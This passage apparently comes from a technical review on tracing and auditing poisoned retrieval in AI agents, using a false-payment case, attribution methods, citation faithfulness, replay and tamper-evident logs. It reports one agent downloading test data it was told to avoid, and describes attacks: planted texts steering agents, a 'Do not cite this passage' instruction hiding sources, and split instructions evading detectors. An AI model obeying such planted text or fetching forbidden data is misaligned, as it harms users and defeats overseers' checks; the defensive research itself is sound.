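| Gradient | 1 | 11% | 33% | 2 |
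| Average attention | 1 | 87% | 75% | 1 |
| AttnTrace | 30 | 96% | 95% | 9 |

Leave-one-out missed about three-quarters of the poisoned texts, as the payments example suggests. Shapley values were limited mainly by the number of orders. With 20 orders instead of 10, they matched TracLLM's 89% on Natural Questions but took twice as long as TracLLM.

Testing each text alone was fast and accurate because most of the poisoned texts could cause the error by themselves. When Wang and colleagues planted two texts that misled GPT-4o-mini only together, testing each text alone found 36% of them and TracLLM found 91%. In a similar test, AttnTrace found 99%.

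These scores count how many planted texts a method found, which is not quite the same as measuring influence. If the model ignored one of the five planted texts, a method that correctly ranked it low would get a lower score. ContextCite's own tests measured the effect of removing texts. Average attention came close to ContextCite in those tests on Llama 3 but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. AttnTrace's lead over ContextCite may therefore be smaller on other models or under other measures.

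The best way to check any method's results is to remove the texts it identified and rerun the model. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-5 on Natural Questions. Removing the five texts that AttnTrace identified cut the rate of false answers from 42% to 4%, the same rate as without an attack.

Researchers who couldn't read GPT-5's attention weights used those of Llama 3.1 8B instead. This substitution works when a text would mislead almost any model, but it is less certain to work when the two models would use the evidence differently. *AttriBoT* (2024), which uses substitute models to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out, found that smaller substitutes matched the original model's scores less closely.

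An attacker can also try to evade the test. Wang and colleagues tried to write poisoned texts that would mislead the model while attracting little attention, but AttnTrace still found them all. Splitting a hostile instruction into four fragments evaded detection more often. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the malicious passages when it could return five texts, and 88% to 98% with ten. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin did poorly on split instructions because they score each text independently.

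### Whether citations name the texts a model used

Asking the model for its sources takes much less computation than any of these tests, but a correct citation may not show where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may answer from memory and then cite a retrieved document that agrees, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful.

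"Faithful" sometimes has a different meaning. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for instance, calls a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, so a high score for faithful citations may not show whether the sources influenced the output.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the ends of other documents, and asked the same questions again. Among new answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered document for it when that document was a random one. The figure was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for those it had cited for something else.

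This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words. Each test added a misleading match, so the result doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. The experiment covered only one model, and the interpretation holds only if adding the phrase didn't change how the model arrived at its answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it reported the new number, and on memory if it repeated the original. Across six open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still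 had a citation.

One model relied on memory more when the change to the date was larger. It drew 4.6% of claims from memory when the false date was two to five years from the original, and 16.3% when it was at least 120 years away, probably because it rejected implausible dates. The largest model often reported the false date but added that the source seemed wrong. An early version of the test left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the apparent reliance on memory.

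The usual automatic check, which tests whether a passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at distinguishing claims drawn from the model's memory from those drawn from retrieved passages. ContextCite also scored at chance on the one model tested, and leave-one-out did only slightly better. Abbas and colleagues explain that when several passages repeat a fact, removing one changes little, whether the model took the fact from the passages or from memory. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, but they mainly detect what the model had memorized. One model could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

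An auditor could adapt the substitution test to the payment by replacing the false account number in B and C with an unused one and rerunning the saved input. If the agent pays the new account, it took the number from those texts. If it pays the old one, it probably found that number elsewhere, perhaps on the invoice. Putting different numbers in B and C would show which text the model copied, although it may originally have used the false number because both texts gave it.

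Attackers can manipulate citations. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which texts supported its answers on Natural Questions, it cited 88% of the poisoned texts. Adding "Do not cite this passage" to those texts reduced the share to 50%. The EchoLeak email used a similar instruction.

Some systems choose which sources to display after writing the answer. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a step that keeps only the documents that directly support the finished answer, which reduced the average list from five documents to 2.31. The shorter list is more convenient for readers, but an auditor still needs the full list, because a text can mislead a model without supporting the final answer.

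### Influence across an agent's steps

A retrieved text can affect an agent's output through a query, a summary or a tool call. If document B supplied the query that found document C, removing B from the final input changes nothing, because C is still there. To measure B's full influence, the auditor has to go back to the first search, remove B, and let the agent continue from there. The agent might then write a different query and find document A.

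The same problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before acting. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) distinguishes between changing the evidence before the model writes its reasoning and changing it afterwards. If the reasoning already contains the false account number, removing B and C may no longer affect the payment.

Sometimes the retrieved text never reaches the model that writes the output. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which one agent writes the final report from a plan and short notes by other agents. An auditor has to trace a claim in such a report to a note and then test which web page influenced the note.

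Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, measure influence by adding an agent's history back one piece at a time, in the original order. If a is the action and Hᵢ is the history up to piece i, the score is

gain(i) = log p(a | Hᵢ) − log p(a | Hᵢ₋₁)

This takes about one call per piece. The method then tests individual sentences within the pieces with the largest gains. In one of its examples, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund because its memory shows that past refunds earned high ratings. The tests covered only eight constructed cases. The score also depends heavily on the order in which the pieces arrive. If B arrives before C and raises the chance of the false payment from 0.01 to 0.9, B gains 4.5 and C gains 0, so an auditor who looked only at the largest gain would miss C.

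*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent itself. The software restores the exact state before a step, changes something, and lets the agent continue several times to measure how often the bad outcome happens again. It can draw a new decision from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch models.

Sampling the decision again would reveal little about the false payment, because with B and C still in the input, the agent would pay the false account again 90% of the time. Replacing the search result with one that contains only A would reduce this to 0, which identifies the result as the cause. The software can also calculate Shapley values for steps. In an artificial case where an error required two bad steps, it gave them nearly equal values of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers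 and simulated tools.

Researchers also disagree about which step counts as the cause. Shah picks the latest step at which a new decision could still have prevented the outcome. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) picks the earliest step that committed the agent to the action. For the second payment to the false account, the earliest step might be when the agent retrieved its saved note, and the latest might be when it decided to pay without checking it. Both answers are useful, but an accuracy score measured under one definition doesn't apply to the other.

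In one example from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a stored memory was the main cause of a disclosure, and the tool calls that followed only carried it out. In another example, a tool result contained a hostile instruction, but the agent was doing what the user had asked. An auditor who blamed the most suspicious text in the record would get the second case wrong.

Several other methods from 2026 compare what an agent did with what it would have done otherwise. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), BACKTRACE compares answers with and without a stored skill, and MemAudit combines each memory's influence score with a check on whether the memories are consistent. These methods work offline or after the event, so they can be used for audits but are too slow to stop a payment.

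### Random answers and closed models

A hosted model may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. Shah explains that the results can depend on how many requests the provider processes together. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed gave exactly the same results on repeated runs.

The auditor should rerun the unchanged input several times before removing any retrieved text. If the agent no longer pays the false account, the provider may have changed the model, and further tests would measure the new model rather than the one that made the payment.

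Smaller effects take more reruns to detect. Twenty runs for each of the eight subsets of A, B and C, or 160 in total, would easily distinguish a probability of 0.9 from 0. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.8 would take about 200 runs per subset by the usual statistical standard.

Repeated runs also work with closed models because the auditor only has to count payments and doesn't need the attention weights or probabilities. Closed models don't expose the former and often don't expose the latter. TracLLM has a version for closed models that compares the wording of each new output with the original. This comparison is less suitable for payments, because a single digit matters more than the rest of the sentence.

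### What to save for later tests

| What to save | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| The complete input at every step, with the start and end of each text | To remove or edit one text and leave the rest unchanged |
| The model's exact version, its settings and any random seed | To rerun the same model under the same conditions |
| The model's queries, summaries and any available reasoning | To follow influence that passes through the agent's own writing |
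| Every tool result as the agent received it | To restart from an intermediate step |
| The collection and the agent's memory as they were | To answer new queries that the agent writes during a rerun |
| The original output and a clear rule for recognising it | To count how often the error returns |

An auditor can test the final model call using only its input and original output. Restarting the agent from an earlier step requires the rest of the run's records, along with simulated tools so that the test doesn't repeat real actions such as sending money. The simulated search needs a copy of the collection as it was during the original run, because the agent may write a different query after the auditor removes a document, and the saved results only cover the original query.

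The auditor should also save every altered input and its output. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps its outputs, hashes of its inputs and the versions of its scoring software, so others can recalculate the results without calling the models again. If a hosted model is likely to be withdrawn, the company should run the tests soon after an incident, because the saved input alone cannot show what that model would have done without B and C.

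## Experiments in reconstructing agent runs from saved logs

An auditor has to rerun the model to measure influence, but can answer other questions about the false payment from the saved records alone. These include where the account number appeared before the agent made the payment and which document the agent cited as the source of the number. Researchers have begun to test how reliably models, programs and people answer such questions.

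### Three questions about one payment

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. The agents were three small commercial models given tasks such as paying a bill. Before each action, the harness prompted the agent to write a short explanation and list the inputs it was relying on, using identifiers such as "in-3".

Yun and colleagues used a fixed rule to pick one action from each run and one value in that action, usually something like the recipient's account number. Of 96 candidate runs, 64 had a suitable action. They asked three questions about each value:

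- Did it appear in the user's request?
- Which earlier records contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

The answers to the last two questions are sets of records. If s is the value, H contains every record from before the action in which s appears:

H = { e : e came before the action and contains s }

J contains the members of H that the agent cited:

J = H ∩ { m(b) : b ∈ B }

B is the list of identifiers the agent cited, and m is a saved table that links each identifier to an exact record. Each row of the table is called a binding. The symbol ∩ means that J keeps only records that are in both sets.

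Suppose the payments agent's inputs were the user's request (in-1), the invoice (in-2), B (in-3), C (in-4) and A (in-5), and the agent cited in-4 and in-5 when it paid. If the invoice gives no account number, only B and C contain the false one, so H = {B, C}. The bindings show that the agent cited C and A, so

J = {B, C} ∩ {C, A} = {C}

A is excluded because it gives a different account number. The bank's confirmation repeats the false number, but it isn't in H because it arrived after the payment.

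Without the bindings, the investigator can still work out H but not J. J would contain both B and C if in-4 and in-5 stood for them, but would be empty if in-4 and in-5 stood for the request and the invoice. An investigator might correctly guess from the order of the search results that in-4 is C, but could not confirm it from the evidence.

Some citation questions have a definite answer without the bindings. If the agent's list of citations is empty, or no earlier record contains the value, J is empty whatever the identifiers stand for. This was true of 18 of the 64 cases. In another 18, the agent left out the list altogether, and an investigator can report that omission as a finding. The other 28 cases needed the bindings.

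### Correct answers without supporting evidence

Yun and colleagues gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the evidence for each case with and without the bindings. They scored each answer on whether it matched the complete record, which the models didn't have, and separately on whether it was exactly the answer that the supplied evidence justified. If a case needed the bindings and the model didn't have them, the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

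In one case, the agent read a bill, paid the account listed on it, and cited in-3. Sonnet correctly concluded that in-3 was the bill both with and without the bindings, but without them its conclusion was a guess.

Such guesses were common. Without the bindings, Sonnet made unsupported claims in 26 of the 28 cases that needed them and declined to answer in the other 2. Of those claims, 22 happened to be right. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, of which 12 were right. The table covers the citation question in all 64 cases.

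| | Without bindings | With bindings |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: matched the complete record | 46 | 49 |
| Sonnet: justified by the supplied evidence | 26 | 49 |
| Luna: matched the complete record | 43 | 49 |
| Luna: justified by the supplied evidence | 38 | 49 |
| Matching program: justified by the supplied evidence | 64 | 64 |

The bindings hardly increased the number of correct answers Sonnet gave, because it had already guessed most of them. But an investigator who received Sonnet's 26 unsupported claims could not have told the 22 right ones from the 4 wrong ones. Asking a second model would not have solved this, because in 11 cases both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

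Without the bindings, Sonnet correctly listed the earlier records containing the value in all 64 cases, so its unsupported claims did not come from failing to find the value. In a separate experiment, adding the agent's explanation and citations to the log of tool calls did not make the value easier to find. Luna's score for listing the records that contained it fell from 60 to 55, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63.

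Yun and colleagues also replaced identifiers such as in-3 with random labels, which might have discouraged guessing from the numbers. Luna's unsupported claims in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

The matching program searched for the exact value, looked up the cited identifiers if it had the bindings, and otherwise reported that the answer could not be determined. Its score was perfect partly because it applies the same rules that define a justified answer. Still, the result shows that a program can answer these questions mechanically, so there is little reason to leave them to a model. Even with the bindings, each model got 15 of the 64 citation questions wrong. The most common errors were including a record that didn't belong and declining to answer when the evidence was sufficient.

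### How far the result carries

The 64 cases came from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank. When Yun and colleagues gave each task equal weight, the bindings raised Sonnet's share of justified answers by 32 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 15 to 51. Luna's share rose by 14 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 30, so the benefit is clearer for Sonnet.

Both models ran with reasoning turned off, and stronger models that reason before answering might decline more often. No human investigators took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would guess as readily. Yun and colleagues removed the bindings deliberately, so they didn't measure how often real logs lack them. They also chose the cases without regard to whether an attack had succeeded. The study therefore tests whether a reader can identify a cited source, which is easier than discovering that someone has poisoned it.

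The matching is strict, so an invoice that prints an account number in groups of four digits would not match a payment instruction that prints it without spaces. A company could remove spaces before matching, but it would have to apply the same rule to every record.

Yun and colleagues recommend saving the bindings along with the content of the records. The bindings also have to include the run, because identifiers apply only within a single run. In-4 refers to C in this run and may refer to a holiday calendar in the next. A company exporting part of a log for an outside investigator can easily lose the bindings by sending the texts and the agent's answer without the table that connects them.

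### When nobody saved the bindings

An investigator without bindings can try to infer the source from context. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried this on research papers written by AI agents, checking whether each number came from the experiment it was supposed to describe. About four in five unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched for the value accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

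Their program also uses the surrounding words:

1. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that matches the number after rounding.
2. It scores each entry by how closely the words in its label match the words around the number in the paper.
3. It repeats the process with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one.
4. It certifies the number if its best score passes a threshold and beats the scores of all ten decoys.

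If r decoys score at least as high as the real number, the program calculates

p = (1 + r) / 11

and requires p to be at most 0.1. Only r = 0 meets this condition, since a single decoy gives 2/11, or 0.18.

Human annotators who hadn't seen the program's results agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications, or 92%. However, the program certified only about 23% of the claims, and the annotators could trace more than half of the rest. A failed match is therefore poor evidence that a number is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, traced more claims than the program but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

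An account number is long enough that accidental matches would be rare. But the surrounding words wouldn't help much in telling B from C, which make the same claim about the same supplier. An inferred link would be a useful lead in the payments case, but the investigator should label it as inferred.

Sometimes the log doesn't show the retrieval. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) describe a case in which a poisoned file in the knowledge base of GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that writes research reports, led to a false report. The log contained the user's task, the research plan, the web pages visited and the calls to the model. An analyst could use it to rule out the other likely causes, but no entry showed which operation had loaded the poisoned text. The program's code had 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside data, and an analyst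 could rule out only 377 of them from the log.

Cai and colleagues' tool, Origin, maps the code to the agent's functions, such as planning or retrieving from a knowledge base. An analyst can then ask which code carries retrieved text into the model's prompt. In tests on eight attacks across five applications, they found the correct call every time with two or four queries. Origin finds only the line of code, so the analyst also needs a log of what that line loaded to find the poisoned file. If there is no log, the developers at least learn where to add logging.

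Origin is designed for applications in which the program fixes the order of steps. It usually can't determine the source when the model chooses the next tool, as it does in the payments agent. A company with such an agent has to record each retrieval as it happens.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the traces that OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, leaves behind. The investigators read its code and compared its stored data before and after known actions (differential analysis). They warn that the same input can leave different traces, because the model helps decide which tools to use. So even if OpenClaw usually leaves a certain file after reading an email, the file's absence is only weak evidence that it didn't read one.

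### Graphs that link conclusions to evidence

A reviewer of a long run often starts from a conclusion and wants to know what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present software that runs alongside a coding agent and turns its session into a graph with three layers:

- Trace records are the saved messages, tool calls and results, which a program extracts by fixed rules.
- Evidence nodes group records that belong together, such as a command and its output, or represent an object such as a file or a plot.
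- Workflow nodes group evidence nodes into phases, such as inspecting data or checking a result.

A model builds the upper two layers and draws links between nodes, with types such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In the payments case, a reviewer could start from the agent's statement that it had paid the supplier's current account, follow a "supports" link to the search, and open B, C and A. If the model had also drawn a "supports" link from A, the reviewer would discover the mistake only by reading A.

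Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent analysed air-quality readings, and the graph linked the reported daily pattern back to the plot, the tables and the script that produced them. It also showed that the first script had failed and how the agent repaired it. In the other, the agent added a function to a Python library. The graph showed that the agent had added a safeguard only after the first tests had passed, which was not apparent from the final code.

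Kim and colleagues ran no user study and did not measure how many of the links were wrong. The two sessions show that a reviewer can use such a graph to answer questions, but not how far to trust it. The researchers acknowledge that the model may group records wrongly, and they propose rebuilding the same session several times to see whether the graph changes. They also recommend replacing the model's choices with fixed rules wherever possible. Bindings would allow fixed rules for citations, because a program can link an identifier to a record.

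Experts who assessed *Graph of Trace* (2026), a similar tool for scientific agents, judged 98% of the nodes and 96% of the links to be correct. These percentages don't account for links missing from the graph. Kim and colleagues suggest that the tool relies on the agent's own reports of its work, in which case a graph could accurately reproduce a misleading report. *AgentTrails* (2026), which rebuilds such graphs from logs in time order, notes that no benchmarks with known correct answers exist for judging the graphs' quality.

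### Letting a model draft the findings

A company with busy agents can't have people read every decision. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, survey research on AI trading agents and propose a way to use a model for reviews without relying on its word. Ordinary software would keep the records, replay decisions, and compare the agent's accounts with those of the broker. A separate model would reconstruct timelines and draft findings, under these rules:

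- It can read the records but cannot change them.
- Every finding cites the identifiers of the records it rests on, and how strong each one is as evidence.
- The model comes from a different family than the agent's, because related models may share blind spots.
- A person approves each finding after checking the cited records.

An invented example in the survey shows why outside records matter. An agent buys NVIDIA shares after reading an altered headline. Its own records list 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement lists 2,800. Comparing the two reveals the difference, even if the agent's explanation is consistent with its own records. The payments company could compare the agent's list of payments with its bank statement in the same way.

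Ren and colleagues have not built or tested this system, and existing trading agents may not keep enough records for it. To reconstruct a decision, Ren and colleagues look for five things: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between each order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete of the studies they classified recorded three of the five.

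Read-only access stops the model from changing the records, but the model can still misread them. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that reviews scientific papers and keeps a log of the evidence it finds. Two people checked 120 of the system's comments against the log entries cited in them, and checked those entries against the papers. The entries supported 98.3% of the comments, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Some of the unfaithful entries contained numbers from the wrong row or column of a table.

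The citations in those cases led to a real entry, but it was a note the model had written. The same could happen in the payments case if a finding cited the agent's saved note about the supplier instead of C. Findings should therefore cite the original text, with its hash, and a model's notes should be treated as claims to check.

Requiring exact quotations makes part of this checking automatic. The instructions in *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that looks for patterns across many agent runs, require a run identifier and a word-for-word quotation for each piece of evidence. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in that run, but someone still has to decide whether it supports the conclusion. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the validity of such conclusions among the field's open problems.

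### Studies with human investigators

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test with people. The system it describes carries out scientific research and saves every query, result and version of its code. The researchers had the system write a paper from one of its runs, then inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight reviewers had an hour to find the errors. Four received the paper and the code, and the other four also received the saved records and an audit agent, a model that answers questions about the run.

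| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The second group had both the records and the audit agent, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some planted errors may have been impossible to find without the logs.

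The group with the audit agent reported 33 errors, 14 of which matched planted ones. The other 19 may include real mistakes that nobody planted. The audit agent also made mistakes, which a reviewer who trusted it would have repeated. In one case, it withdrew an error it had flagged after a reviewer challenged it using a figure in the paper.

A separate experiment without human reviewers gives a better idea of what the records contribute. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a research report, falsified 25, and asked a model to find the false ones. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged claims that were false, with recall R, the share of false claims that the model flagged:

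F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the model must have missed most of the false claims without the records.

How the records were organised also mattered. In another system's records, the researchers inflated a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught the change. The relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure instead of stating it. The three audits that missed the change had the evidence available but didn't connect it to the claim.

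The audit agent also helped uncover a real incident in which DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data it had been instructed to avoid and later used predictions derived from that data. The audit agent traced the predictions to the download and identified the research round when it happened. The researchers then restored the run to an earlier point, blocked the source and continued. The investigation was close to a retrieval audit because it started from a suspicious result and worked back to material the agent should not have fetched.

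*SherAgent* (2026) studied ten security practitioners who used a model to investigate attacks in ordinary computer logs. The tool saved them about 10 to 20 minutes per case. An older model in the same research produced plausible but incorrect reports that failed human checks, so the time saved is useful only if the findings are correct. Cai and colleagues tested how well four people labelled functions in an application's code, with no incident to investigate. None of these studies asked people to trace a poisoned document through an agent's records.

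### What matching can settle

Deterministic matching can settle a question if its answer depends only on whether values are the same, which record came first, or what an identifier stood for. It cannot interpret what a text means or decide whether someone acted properly. For the false payment, the division might look like this:

| Question | How to answer it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
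| Did the user supply the false account number? | Matching | The exact request |
| Which earlier texts contained it? | Matching | The texts and their order |
| Which of those texts did the agent cite? | Matching | The bindings |
| Did the money go where the agent's record says? | Matching | The bank's own record |
| Does the note "use the supplier's new bank" repeat C's claim? | Judgement | The note and C |
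| Should the agent have checked the new account first? | Judgement, unless a written rule covers it | The company's policy and the user's instructions |
| Was C a forgery or an honest mistake? | Judgement | Who supplied C, and what the supplier says |
| Did C cause the payment? | An experiment | The saved input and the same model |

Even where the agent cited C, the citation wouldn't prove that C influenced the payment.

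Someone still has to judge which value to search for before matching begins. A model could help by suggesting texts that repeat the false claim without the account number, as long as a person reads them before anyone treats them as findings.

An investigator should run the matching program first, then use people or models for the remaining questions. If the bindings are missing, the report should state that the cited source is unresolved and list the available evidence. If the company later recovers the bindings from a backup, the investigator can rerun the same check and replace "unresolved" with a supported answer.

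## Protecting, keeping and deleting retrieval records

Every method of tracing the false payment assumes that nobody has changed the records since the harness wrote them. Suppose the person who planted B and C works for the company and can edit the log. That person could remove both texts from the record of the search, leaving only A, and an investigator would conclude that the model had ignored the true account. OWASP's call for immutable logs addresses this risk, but whoever administers the storage can usually change the logs. People may still be able to change entries in a tamper-evident log, but a check will reveal that they did.

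### Linking each record to the one before

The usual method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each record also depends on the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining the two pieces end to end. The first record uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. Because each hash depends on the one before, the latest hash depends on every record in the log.

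Suppose the search for the supplier's bank details is record 4,118, and the employee removes B and C from it. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Hash saved at the time | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,117: an earlier search | e09c… | e09c… |
| 4,118: the search for bank details, edited | 7a15… | c3d8… |
| 4,119: the model's input | 19f2… | 84b0… |
| 4,120: the payment | d46e… | 2e97… |

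An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that it stops matching at record 4,118. If the employee also replaces that record's saved hash, the mismatch moves to record 4,119, because the harness calculated the hash of 4,119 from the old value. To hide the edit, the employee has to replace every later hash as well.

An ordinary computer can recalculate the hashes of a million short records in seconds, and the rewritten log will then pass any check that relies on the log alone. The employee could also delete the newest records, because the remaining chain would still be valid.

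### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

Both tricks fail if someone outside the company already has a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the company sends its latest hash to its auditor at 10:00 every day. If the employee rewrites the log or deletes its newest records that afternoon, the chain will no longer contain the hash that the auditor received. To avoid detection, the employee would have to find different records that produce the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for SHA-256.

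The outsider could be an auditor, a client or a service that timestamps data. The hash gives the outsider no readable information about the company's searches, and storing one every hour takes only about 280 kB a year. A record is unprotected until the next hourly hash leaves the company. The payment search took place at 09:14, so an employee could change its record before 10:00 without leaving a mismatch.

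A digital signature shows that the log came from the company, because only someone with the private key can produce the signature and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But a company that holds its own private key can rewrite the log and sign the new version, so it still needs an outsider.

Signing the log after an incident also can't show that nobody changed it earlier, because the signature protects the record only from then on (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable Agents*). If the payments company discovers the loss on 20 November and signs its log that day, the signature can't rule out changes made between 12 and 20 November.

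Shah and Kathrotia did not design their record format to protect against an operator who can rewrite the store. Their hash-chained records can therefore protect a company against a misbehaving agent, but a customer who distrusts the company also needs the outside copy.

### Proving that one record is in the log

To check a single record against the latest hash in a plain hash chain, an auditor needs every later record. In a log of 1,048,576 records of 500 bytes each, checking one from the middle requires about 262 MB of other records, many of which may concern other customers.

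A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. The software hashes each record, joins each pair of neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, then repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. Eight records give eight hashes at the bottom, then four, two and one. An outsider holds the root, just as they would hold the latest hash of a chain.

To prove that record 5 is among the eight, the company gives the auditor the record and three hashes: H(record 6), the combined hash of records 7 and 8, and the combined hash of records 1 to 4. The auditor then calculates

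a = H( H(record 5) || H(record 6) )

b = H( a || hash of 7–8 )

root = H( hash of 1–4 || b )

and compares the result with the root that the outsider holds. This is called an inclusion proof. If anyone has changed record 5, the result won't match.

Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't receive any other record, but the proof contains the hash of a neighbouring record, and someone who can guess that record's exact contents could confirm the guess. Adding a random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

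A company can combine the two structures by building a tree from each hour's records and linking the hourly roots in a chain. A system that makes a million searches a day would have about 42,000 records per tree, so an inclusion proof within one tree would need at most 16 hashes. The auditor would also need the later roots to check that tree against the chain's latest hash.

An inclusion proof covers only the record the company chooses to show. The company could prove that a search returning A is in the log without disclosing another search in the same run that returned B and C. An auditor needs all the records of the run to be sure of seeing both.

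### False records and missing ones

These checks show that the records have not changed since the outsider received the hash, but not that they were true or complete to begin with.

| Problem | Does a check against the outside hash reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a record after the outsider receives the hash | Yes |
| Someone deletes the newest records covered by the hash | Yes |
| Someone edits a record before the outsider receives the hash | No |
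| The harness records that A reached the model, although it cut off the account number | No |
| The agent reads a file, and the harness doesn't record it | No |

A hash chain preserves a false record as it was written. An unlogged retrieval leaves no gap in the chain, because the harness links the next record it writes to the last one. If Microsoft had put Copilot's audit log in a hash chain in June 2025, the chain would have passed every check even though the log omitted files that Copilot had read.

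Nian and colleagues describe the same difficulty for whole phases of a run, such as a retry or an approval. Their measure of coverage can't distinguish a phase that didn't happen from one that happened without a record. They suggest that software could mark the start and end of each phase, but treat this as an open problem. Such markers would expose an approval that started and never finished, but not one for which the software wrote no markers.

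The vector store can provide a second set of numbers by numbering every search it answers, with the harness copying each number into its record. A harness log that jumps from 58,202 to 58,204 is then missing a search. Gaps would also reveal queries that someone sent straight to the store. The company could also check its bank statement for payments that have no matching run.

Neither comparison helps if the agent reads from a source that keeps no count, such as a file on a server. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker could steer the agent to such an unlogged source, or flood the harness with events until its log buffer overflows and it skips records, and that their format does not solve either problem. They also cite a shared memory system that blocks leaks by checking where its data came from. The system needed a record of 75% to 90% of those origins to stop the leaks measured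 in tests, so partial logging may give little protection.

### *Auditable Agents*: what an audit needs

Tamper-evidence is only one of five conditions that Nian and colleagues set for a sound audit. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this, and auditing means reconstructing what happened from that evidence.

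The result of an audit can be written as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding on whether the action complied with policy, r is the chain of responsibility and σ is the protection on the records. Each part depends on a different condition.

| Condition | Question for the auditor | Example from the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The search and payment, with their details |
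| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any blocked attempt, retry or approval before the payment |
| Policy checkability | Can the record show whether the agent complied? | Whether someone had approved the new account |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The clerk, the agent and the tools it called |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A signed hash chain |

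They measure action recoverability in two ways. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the average share of necessary details recorded for those actions. A log that lists every search but omits the queries and results has full coverage and very low fidelity. OpenTelemetry's default settings produce similar records.

Nian and colleagues allow three results when checking records against a policy: compliance, violation and undecidable. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every payment to a new account. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule, however many events it contains. Nian and colleagues prove that the same is true of any rule that depends on a detail missing from every relevant record.

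One scale for evidence integrity runs from 0 to 3. Entries at level 0 have no protection. Level 1 is append-only storage, where nobody can delete or reorder entries, and level 2 adds a hash chain. Level 3 adds digital signatures so that a third party can check the log. The scale doesn't require the signer to be independent of the log's owner, so a company could reach level 3 and still replace the whole log.

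They propose three kinds of mechanism: checking the code before deployment, controlling and recording actions as they happen, and recovering evidence afterwards. They test each kind with a tool of their own.

The code-checking tool produced 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects. These findings are signs of weak security but don't measure missing logs, and many may be false positives. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an automatic filter classed 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives.

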